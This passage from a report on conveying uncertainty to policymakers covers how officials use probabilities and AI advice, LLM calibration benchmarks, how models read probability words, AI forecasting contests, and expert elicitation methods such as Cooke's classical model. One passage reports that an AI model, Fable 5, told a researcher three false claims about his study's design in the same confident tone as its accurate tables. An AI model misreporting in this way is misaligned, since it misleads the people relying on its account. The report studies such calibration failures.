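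When an analyst gives a single figure, the analyst chooses the assumptions behind it and the official cannot see that choice. A range, even a wide one, is useful if the decision would be the same at both ends. The usual objection to ranges is that officials can't use them and will pick whichever end suits them. The experiments give this some support, since officials often ignore how precise an estimate is.

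Vague words and false certainty both avoid stating how uncertain a judgement is. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told President Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out that this definite-sounding phrase doesn't show whether the prospect was good enough to justify sending them. The best option could have had a 20% or an 80% chance of success.

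### Tests with AI advice

None of the experiments with officials described above used an AI advisor. Several recent experiments tested AI advice, but apparently none measured how serving officials use probabilities from an AI system.

The most worrying result is that AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could choose not to answer questions. In one study, people without AI advice withheld an answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult an AI tool did so far less often. In a later study, access to advice also nearly doubled people's confidence. The effect persisted when the advice was wrong and when people could earn money for accuracy. An official who would have told the minister that nobody knows might pass on the AI's answer instead.

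The policymakers in Paris, by contrast, may have changed their estimates too little. The difference may be due to how strong people's initial opinions are. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged from an image whether someone was over 21, then received an AI recommendation in words. The results suggest that people stick to their first view, especially when they are confident in it, and respond differently to advice that confirms it than to advice that contradicts it. An AI advisor could therefore influence officials too much on subjects that are new to them and too little on subjects where they already have firm views.

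*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) comes closer to a government setting. Its online participants play city managers making a forecast. They then receive advice labelled as coming from a human expert or one of two kinds of AI, and can revise the forecast. But they do not answer to voters or a council for the result.

Some findings about human advisors probably apply to AI too. An official who neglects sample size or fails to make probabilities add up to 100% will probably do so whoever wrote the brief. Findings about trust are less likely to transfer, because trust depends on what people believe about the source. A range that seems honest from a statistician might seem automatic from software. Unlike a human advisor, an AI system has no career to protect by being vague, but the official who relies on it does, and may prefer a system whose vague answers make it easier to avoid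 blame.

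## Whether an AI model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

A language model can attach a percentage to any answer, and an official who reads "90%" will want to know whether such answers are right nine times in ten. People who test AI models call this percentage the model's confidence. It is the stated probability that the answer is correct, whereas confidence on the IPCC's scale describes how well founded a judgement is.

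### Getting a number out of a model

Language models write by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picking one. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the raw probabilities are 30%, 6%, 3% and 1%, A's rescaled probability is 75%. For questions with short open answers, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true or false and compared the probabilities of those two words (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024).

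Token probabilities are harder to use for a policy brief, which contains thousands of tokens and could express each finding in many ways. If a model's probability is split between "gas use falls" and "households burn less gas", each phrase gets a lower probability even though the two differ only in wording. Users also can't see these probabilities for many commercial models.

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often the model gives the same answer. Eight matching answers out of ten would suggest 80% confidence. But MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that this measures the model's confidence in itself, which can be high even when the model is wrong. A model that mistakes the seven papers on the insulation pilot for seven independent studies will probably do so on every run.

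The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is, in words or as a number. This works with any model, and the reply is usually the only signal an official sees. But the model generates its confidence figure like any other text, so the figure may depend on how the request is worded. Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found such figures less accurate than token probabilities.

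### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error is the average gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |average confidence in bin *b* − accuracy in bin *b*|

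Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total number of answers.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six AI models on the work of a junior financial analyst. Each model answered 41 questions from a folder of documents, three times each, and rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. In one version of the test, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the other, it also held many irrelevant ones. The table shows how Anthropic's Fable 5 did when the irrelevant documents were included.

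| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59% | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% | 25.8 |
| 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% | 28.0 |
| 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% | 20.0 |
| 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 4.6 |

The expected calibration error is (6 × 25.8 + 5 × 28.0 + 26 × 20.0 + 81 × 4.6) / 118, or about 10 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 19 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Of that model's 123 answers, 118 were in the top bin, with an average confidence of 98%, and the model got 81% of those 118 right.

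The measure ignores the direction of each gap, so it does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. It also changes with the choice of bins, and bins with few answers are unreliable. For example, Fable 5's perfect record at 60–79% is based on only five answers. A model can also reach an error of zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the earlier advisor who gave 70% to all ten events. Many researchers therefore report the Brier score as well.

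### What models mean by "likely"

An AI policy advisor will often express uncertainty in words instead of numbers, and readers may interpret those words differently from the model. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model about each expression ten times and compared the averages with those Mosteller and Youtz collected for people.

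On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and their numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were close to people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. The models' numbers also varied most for this word. For most of the other expressions, the models gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. A reader who takes "unlikely" in its everyday sense will therefore tend to think an event less probable than the model's number for the word implies.

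This upward shift was about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". The difference was borderline significant, and not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. A clearer result is that the models' numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. In this respect, models are closer than people to the official scales, on which the two words are symmetric around 50%.

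The researchers also checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, such as 70, and asked for a word. Then, in a separate query, they gave it that word and asked for a number. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number. Some of that error was unavoidable because a model with a limited set of words has to round. Four models (GPT-5.4 nano and small models from Alibaba, Mistral and Meta) missed by 26 to 28 points on average, which is worse than the 25 points they would have missed by if they had answered 50 every time.

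Such errors in converting between words and numbers matter when one AI system drafts a brief in words and another turns it into a table of risks. The test used the same model to convert in both directions, so a pair of different models may do worse. A ministry that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps for secrecy, should probably not use it for these conversions.

A model's interpretation of a probability word can also depend on the statement it qualifies. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave the same word a higher number when they rated the statement as true than when they rated it as false. The effect was much larger in models than in people. A model that summarises an intelligence assessment could therefore strengthen judgements that agree with its training data and weaken those that depart from it, which are often the more useful ones.

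Language also affects the numbers that models attach to expressions of uncertainty. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested 17 such expressions on older models. GPT-4's median number for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese prompts, and its median for "we doubt" differed by 40. ERNIE-4, trained mainly on Chinese text, differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 expressions. The models' numbers were further from people's in short stories about a man or a woman than in neutral sentences, but whether the story used "he" or "she" made almost no difference.

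Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose a suitable expression of probability for a set of data. In one question, GPT-4 was given the heights of 20 specimens and had to choose how likely the next one was to be below 99, with five options from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 were below 99, so "likely" and "maybe" were both defensible. GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from consistent, and it tended to keep the same expression when the probability rose. Asking it to reason step by step helped on only one of four measures.

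### Whether the words track accuracy

A model may give 85% as the meaning of "very likely" and still be wrong half the time when it uses the phrase. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, therefore used the accuracy of models' answers to estimate what probability each phrase corresponds to. They prompted models to use probability phrases when answering test questions, then recorded which phrases appeared and whether each answer was right. An algorithm chose the probabilities that best fitted these results. Because rare phrases appeared in few answers, the algorithm also pulled the probabilities for similar phrases closer together.

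For GPT-4o on science questions, this method gave "very likely" a value of 36%, compared with 85% in surveys of people, and "almost certain" a value of 68%, compared with 92%. The individual figures are somewhat suspect because "likely" received exactly 0%, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all had the same value. The method may have had few examples of some phrases or rescaled its results.

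Another result makes the case for using a model's own record stronger than those figures alone do. On one set of maths problems, interpreting GPT-4o's confidence words by their human meanings was worse than random guessing for separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while using the fitted values was better than guessing. But GPT-4o and the other models Duan and colleagues tested are old, and newer ones may use the same words quite differently.

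Users are poor at correcting for a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. When shown one of each, they gave the right answer the higher rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' token probabilities favoured the right answer 75–78% of the time, so the models held useful information that their explanations did not convey.

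In a second experiment, with 179 people, long explanations made participants more confident than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for government, where a long brief can look thorough.

The wording of the explanations helped more. Participants were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's token probability, participants' confidence was much closer to the models' accuracy. Participants' own answers did not improve, probably because few of them knew the subjects well enough to find a better answer. An official who can pass a doubtful claim to a specialist should gain more from the warning.

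### How well calibrated recent models are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences between models. Their test has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models cannot train on them. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models went through the questions three times, giving the probability that each answer was right. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and honestly reported 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. The table shows some of the results.

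| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 6.7 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 |

The best models' confidence was informative. A model that is right 76% of the time and reports 76% for every answer would score 0.18, so Claude Opus 4.6 must have given its good answers noticeably higher numbers than its bad ones. Five of the fifteen models did worse than honest guessing. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always do better than older ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. The human result is a weak comparison because it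 comes from one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question.

On questions that nobody could work out, the better models usually reported 25% confidence and, if anything, were right more often than that, so they can recognise when they are guessing. But the prompt had told them that 25 meant guessing, and an official's question would not include that hint.

Models with similar average calibration can differ widely when they are most confident. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 12 to 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematical proofs, and larger errors for the other models. When the models gave their highest confidence rating, GPT-5.2's error was below one point, while Gemini 3.1's was 12 points. A rule that lets the most confident answers through without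 a human check would be much safer with GPT-5.2 than with Gemini 3.1.

Good calibration on one task may not carry over to a harder one. On an easy chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran alongside the financial test, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98% confidence and got 97% of the answers right. On the financial questions, with only the relevant documents in the folder, its confidence was again 98% but it was right 83% of the time. Adding irrelevant documents cut its accuracy to 79% and its average confidence by less than one point. Fable 5 adjusted somewhat more, with confidence falling by about four points while accuracy fell by about twelve. Evidence for a policy question usually has to be found among a lot of other material, so the version with irrelevant documents is closer to policy work.

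These figures probably overstate the problem a little, because Sánchez's grading software rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under the original grading, 72% of wrong answers across the six models with the full folder had a stated confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional regrading, the share was about half, which is still too high for an official to rely on high confidence instead of checking.

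A single confidence rating for a whole answer can also hide differences in accuracy between its parts. When Fable 5 helped Sánchez write his paper, it gave him accurate tables of results and three false claims about the study's design, all in much the same tone. This is a single case, but policy briefs also mix figures and explanations, so a rating for each claim would be more useful than one for the whole document.

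OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests. ConfidenceBench gives little reason to assume that a new version is better calibrated than the one it replaces.

### What forecasting contests add

These tests use questions whose answers are already known, whereas forecasting contests ask about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the outcomes. The contests' scoring rules also penalise overconfidence. By 2026, the best AI systems performed about as well in these contests as the best human forecasters.

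In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoided that problem by having people and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The gap between the teams had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

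Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was leading on 20 August 2026 and that AI systems held five of the top ten places around that time. De Neufville works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

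The leading entrants are mostly specialised systems that search for news, break a question into parts and combine several forecasts. An official who asks a chatbot the same question may get a less accurate forecast, though Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

Some of the systems' success may come from other people's forecasts. About half of ForecastBench consists of questions from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market price, which is itself a probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than the price, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters had not clearly beaten it either, so the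 problem is not specific to AI. But a ministry's question often has no market price to start from.

The results apply to some policy questions more than others. ForecastBench's other questions come from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. They are much like a finance ministry's question about unemployment next quarter, or a foreign ministry's question about whether fighting will increase in a region. The contests are good evidence for these questions, provided the ministry uses a similar system.

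Choosing a policy usually requires a conditional forecast, the probability of one thing if another happens. Alexander lists these among the question types on which AI forecasters are still unproven. They are also hard to score. Suppose an advisor gives a 70% chance of meeting a target for gas use with the insulation grants and a 40% chance without them. If the government introduces the grants, it can eventually score the 70% forecast, but it never learns what would have happened without them, so it can't test the 30-point difference that decided the matter.

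A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead. Governments may be more likely to offer insulation grants when gas is expensive, and high prices reduce gas use on their own. An AI advisor that had learned this pattern could correctly predict lower gas use whenever grants exist, even if the grants contributed little. A minister deciding whether to offer grants needs to know how much the grants themselves would reduce gas use.

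When a policy's outcome is years away or too vague to score, a department can still build a record from forecasts of related short-term events, such as how many households apply in the first six months. It could follow the example of Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists probabilities and reasoning from three AI forecasting companies beside experts' forecasts so anyone can compare them once the outcomes are known.

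### Correcting a model from its record

Suppose an AI advisor has called 200 claims "very likely" and 120 of them turned out to be true. This record supports a probability of 60% for the next such claim, whatever number the model gives when asked what the phrase means. Bad luck cannot explain the shortfall, because if each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, it would be practically impossible for 120 or fewer to be true. The advisor should therefore replace the phrase, but the right replacement depends on the lexicon.

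| Lexicon | Range for "very likely" | Wording that fits 60% |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 90–100% | "About as likely as not" (33–66%) or "more likely than not" (above 50%) |
| US (ICD 203) | 80–95% | "Likely" (55–80%) |
| UK yardstick | about 80–90% ("highly likely") | "Likely" (about 55–75%) |

Of the IPCC's two terms, "more likely than not" is the better choice here because it shows that the record is above 50%. The 60% is itself uncertain. With 200 independent claims, the 95% range is about 53% to 67%. At 67%, an IPCC report could use "likely", while at 53% an American analyst would have to write "roughly even chance" and the British yardstick has no term. The advisor can avoid much of this trouble by writing "about 60%, based on 200 earlier claims".

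A model's overall accuracy may differ from its accuracy on each type of claim. For example, a model might make 200 claims in wording that implies 90% confidence. Of the 100 about published statistics, 90 are true, and of the 100 about the effects of policies, 30 are true. Assigning 90% to every claim produces a Brier score of 0.33. Correcting them all to 60%, the overall accuracy, improves the score to 0.24, and using 90% for the statistics and 30% for the policy effects improves it to 0.15. Using 60% for every claim would lead officials to trust the statistics too little and the policy claims twice as much as they should.

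But dividing the record leaves fewer cases in each group. If the model has used a phrase three times and been right each time, the updating rule from the coin example gives 4/5, or 80%, which is more sensible than 100%. Duan and colleagues found that their fitted values separated right answers from wrong ones better as they increased the training examples from 100 to 500.

The researchers also provide good evidence that a model's stated confidence can be corrected. They used a standard method called isotonic regression, which adjusts a model's confidence scores to match the accuracy observed at each level without reversing their order. On three sets of maths and medical questions, it cut GPT-4o's average calibration error from 13 points to 3. They measured this on questions they had not used to fit the correction, but these were of the same kinds, so a ministry whose questions change from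 year to year should expect a smaller improvement.

A new version of a model may need a new record of how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Duan and colleagues found that values fitted to one model worked fairly well on others, so the old record is a reasonable starting point. Rerunning last year's forecasting questions is not a safe way to build the new record, because the new version's training data may include the outcomes.

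Correcting a model's stated confidence also cannot separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones if the model rated them all about the same. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence in nearly all its answers on the full folder. A correction would lower that to about 81%, so the official would know to expect roughly one in five of those answers to be wrong, but not which ones.

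## Protocols for eliciting probabilities from human experts

The insulation brief could report only "limited evidence and low agreement" on whether the gas savings would last ten years. Following the homes for ten years would answer the question, but the minister has to decide on the grants long before then. In such cases, advisors can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them.

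Elicitation is worthwhile only if the decision depends on the unknown quantity. If a grant programme would pay for itself even if its savings faded after three years, nobody needs to convene a panel to estimate how long the savings will last. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, cite UK government guidance that formal elicitation is "costly in time and resource". Under that guidance, analysts should start with quick, informal estimates and use them to choose which quantities need the full procedure.

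*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses expert elicitation to estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks, because few records link actual losses to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) warns that elicitation for AI risk partly makes up for tests of AI systems that don't measure real-world risk, so improving the tests may be the better remedy. It also reports that few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity.

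### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

When experts meet and agree on a number, the most senior or confident person can have too much influence on it. To reduce this influence, the IPCC advises its authors to record their own views before the discussion. Three widely used protocols also limit it, but differ in how experts exchange views and who produces the final figure.

Delphi is the oldest protocol. An organiser sends the experts questions, which they answer anonymously. The organiser then circulates a summary of the answers, and the experts revise theirs over further rounds. If they still disagree at the end, the organiser combines the answers mathematically. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one without repercussions. But experts who see the group's average may move towards it just because it is the average, so a narrower spread in the last round doesn't prove that the experts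 have learned anything.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet and review the evidence, then each privately writes down a range and a central estimate. A facilitator displays these judgements and leads a discussion of why they differ. The group then agrees on one probability distribution, which should represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The facilitator shows the experts what the distribution implies, and they adjust it until they all accept it. Drury and colleagues describe a version in which experts give estimates only after the discussion, which leaves no record of what each believed beforehand.

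SHELF gives the official a single answer and the reasons for it. It depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to keep a persuasive expert from winning by persistence. But the group has to agree on numbers, not just on a phrase as Kent's colleagues did.

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first investigate the question and give a private estimate. They then discuss the evidence and their reasoning as a group, privately revise their estimates, and leave the organisers to average the results. Nobody has to agree with anybody. IDEA's best-known feature is a question in four steps:

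1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the limits first keeps the best guess from acting as an anchor. People asked for a 90% range usually give one that is too narrow, so the fourth step lets experts choose a range they find natural and then say how confident they are in it. Suppose an expert thinks that between 40% and 80% of the first-year gas saving will remain after ten years, with a best guess of 65% and 60% confidence in the range. To turn this into a 90% range, the organisers multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 65 − 25 × 1.5 = 27.5%, and the upper limit becomes 65 + 15 × 1.5 = 87.5%.

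This correction is only as accurate as the expert's answer to the fourth step. If an expert reports 60% confidence but their ranges contain the truth only a third of the time, the corrected range will still be too narrow. Detecting this overconfidence requires testing the expert on questions with known answers.

### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed such a test at Delft in the 1980s. In his "classical model", experts answer the government's questions along with seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The better experts do on the seed questions, the more weight their other answers get. One seed question for glaciologists asked for the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010. Specialists could make an informed estimate but were unlikely to remember the figure.

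For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. These numbers create four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 seed questions, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values should fall in the four intervals.

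The calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from these. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives a formula that, with *n* for the actual count in an interval and *e* for the expected one, amounts to

2 × Σ *n* ln(*n*/*e*)

An expert with 1, 9, 9 and 1 gets zero, because every logarithm is ln 1. The table shows the calculation for an expert with 6, 5, 4 and 5.

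| True value falls | Expected | Actual | *n* ln(*n*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% estimate | 1 | 6 | 10.75 |
| Between the 5% and 50% estimates | 9 | 5 | −2.94 |
| Between the 50% and 95% estimates | 9 | 4 | −3.24 |
| Above the 95% estimate | 1 | 5 | 8.05 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 12.62 |

Doubling the total gives 25.23. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. Analysts find it by comparing the result with a chi-square distribution, a standard statistical curve, with three degrees of freedom when experts give three percentiles (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*). A result of zero gives a score of 1, and 25.23 gives about 0.00001. The second expert's 90% ranges missed the truth 11 times out of 20, when they should have missed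 about twice.

Smaller errors lower the score less. An expert with counts of 3, 8, 7 and 2, who missed five times, still scores about 0.27. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would average only about 0.5 over many sets of questions, because the counts vary by chance.

Cooke does not use the Brier score to weight experts, and illustrates why with an example. Two forecasters each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, with 100 days at each of ten levels from 5% to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5 of the 100 days at 5%, on 15 of those at 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days below 50% and always rains on days above. The first is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, about 0.08 compared with 0.17. Cooke thinks this shows that such scores are unfit for weighting experts. But the second forecaster's probabilities separated the wet days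 from the dry ones perfectly, and a correction like the one in the previous section would make those forecasts perfect. Cooke's model makes no such correction and would give this forecaster no weight.

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, analysts take a span that covers all the experts' estimates and the true value if they know it, and add a margin at both ends. If *p* is the probability of an interval and *r* is its share of the span, the score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), averaged over the questions. Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores

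2 × [0.05 ln(0.05/0.40) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.10)] = 1.15

Another expert who answers 45, 50 and 55 has an information score of 1.76. Halving the range therefore raises the information score by about half, whereas poor calibration can cut the calibration score by a factor of thousands.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. The cut-off also gives experts a reason to be honest, because in the long run they maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe.

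The last step is to average the experts' distributions, not their percentiles. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a similar error with best guesses. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the true number was 200. The median of their combined distribution was close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

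### The ice-sheet elicitation

Coastal planners need to know how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level. Satellites have observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, and computer models still represent some of the important processes poorly. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore asked 22 experts at two-day workshops in Washington and near London in 2018, and published the results in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). Researchers have since repeated the exercise with AI models, as the next section describes.

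The experts gave 5%, 50% and 95% estimates for snow accumulation, surface runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea. They did this for three ice sheets (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica), four dates from 2050 to 2300, and two warming paths, one levelling off at 2°C in 2100 and the other at 5°C. This came to 72 quantities, plus 16 seed questions. They could discuss the questions but answered them privately, which took about six to eight hours. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could change their answers, but few did.

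The experts also judged whether extreme outcomes would occur together. For example, they estimated how likely Greenland's runoff would be to exceed its 95% estimate if its discharge did. If the two were independent, the probability would be 5%. These links affect the total when analysts add the ice sheets together. For 2300 with 5°C of warming, adding the three separate 95% estimates gives 12.1 metres, which would be right only if all three ice sheets reached their extremes together. Treating them as independent gives 8.2 metres, and using the experts' own answers gives 9.7 metres. An AI policy advisor who adds up the worst cases in a table would wrongly assume that they all occur together.

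Far fewer than 22 experts determined the result. The researchers dropped the answers of one expert who had misread the baseline and another who had used different definitions. Of the remaining 20, only eight had a calibration score above the cut-off of 0.01. The supplement by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues shows that two of those eight carried 58% of the weight. The expert with the highest information score on the seed questions had a calibration score of 0.000007 and got no weight. The cut-off that gave the best combined score would have left only the top two, so the researchers set a lower one to include more experts.

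Policymakers received full probability distributions. The table shows the results for 2100, in centimetres above the sea level in 2000. The totals include estimates from earlier work for the expansion of warmer seawater, melting glaciers and changes in water stored on land.

| Warming | Ice sheets: median | Ice sheets: 5–95% range | Total rise: median | Total rise: 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
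| 2°C | 26 | 3–81 | 69 | 36–126 |
| 5°C | 51 | 7–178 | 111 | 62–238 |

The researchers concluded that planners should consider a sea-level rise of more than two metres this century. They also criticised the IPCC's 2013 assessment for reporting only "likely" ranges, which they took to run from the 17th to the 83rd percentile. At 5°C of warming, the ice-sheet contribution by 2200 is 2.5 metres at the 83rd percentile but 7.5 metres at the 95th, and a city planning a nuclear plant or a storm barrier needs both figures.

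The choice of experts affected these results more than the exact weights did. For 2100 at 5°C, the eight experts' median was 43 cm with performance weights and 46 cm with equal weights, before the researchers added about 8 cm for ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate. In a separate calculation that assumed independence, the median was 81 cm with equal weights for all 20 experts and 51 cm with the optimised weights. An official told only that a panel of 22 experts expects half a metre would not know that most of them had no influence on the figure, or that including them could have raised it considerably.

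### Performance weights and equal weights

Cooke's model takes much more work than a simple average, so it should do better on new questions to justify the effort. Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that Cooke's performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in all but one of 33 studies, but this test favours the performance weights because the same questions were used to set them. The answers to the government's own questions usually take years to arrive, so researchers set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest.

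Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method performed well on questions not used to build it, and whether it rewarded honesty on each question. To test the first, he left out one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. According to Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, performance weights won in 9 of Clemen's 14 studies. If wins and losses were equally likely, a result at least that good would occur about 21% of the time. Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of those 26 comparisons.

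Cooke put the probability of getting such a result by luck at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005, and even that overstates the evidence a little because the two comparisons from each study share the same experts. Cooke also suggested that Clemen's results were worse partly because removing a question raises the relative weight of experts who answered it badly, and the test then uses that question. This explanation is plausible.

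The later study by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi is much larger, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions from 49 elicitations. They set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions in each elicitation and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49, which is very unlikely to be luck. They scored better overall because their ranges were narrower, even though their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

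Whether a narrower but slightly less reliable range is better depends on the decision. A department choosing between two similar budgets may benefit from it. A coastal authority that would lose a town if the sea rose above the range has more reason to prefer the range from equal weights, or at least to look at both.

Performance weights also improved best guesses, but by less than combining distributions did. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the middle of their equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times as large as using the most refined performance weights. Errors were therefore about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights. An organisation that lacks the resources for seed questions can still get much of the benefit by asking experts for ranges and combining their distributions with equal weights.

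The same study gives good evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty. The researchers shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of the panel's answers. If the apparent differences in skill were only due to luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. They generally did not, although luck could still explain the differences in perhaps a fifth of the studies. About three-quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of calibration.

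Cooke invented the method and wrote or co-wrote most of this evidence. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe criticized the method in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2015. A reply with the same title (2015) objected that they had ignored the public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights help. They have a point, because the existing studies were commissioned by clients and the analysts chose the seed questions. But 49 studies of professionals working in their own fields are still better evidence than the apparent fairness of equal weights, which is the usual argument for them.

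### Who answers, and which questions test them

The choice of experts can bias a panel's results. Bamber and colleagues selected active researchers based on their publications and involvement in related projects, and sought a balance of age, gender and specialism. Nine other people were invited but did not take part, four because they could not come and five because they did not want to. If those five doubted that anyone could make numerical estimates about the ice sheets in 2300, the panel lost some of its most sceptical potential members.

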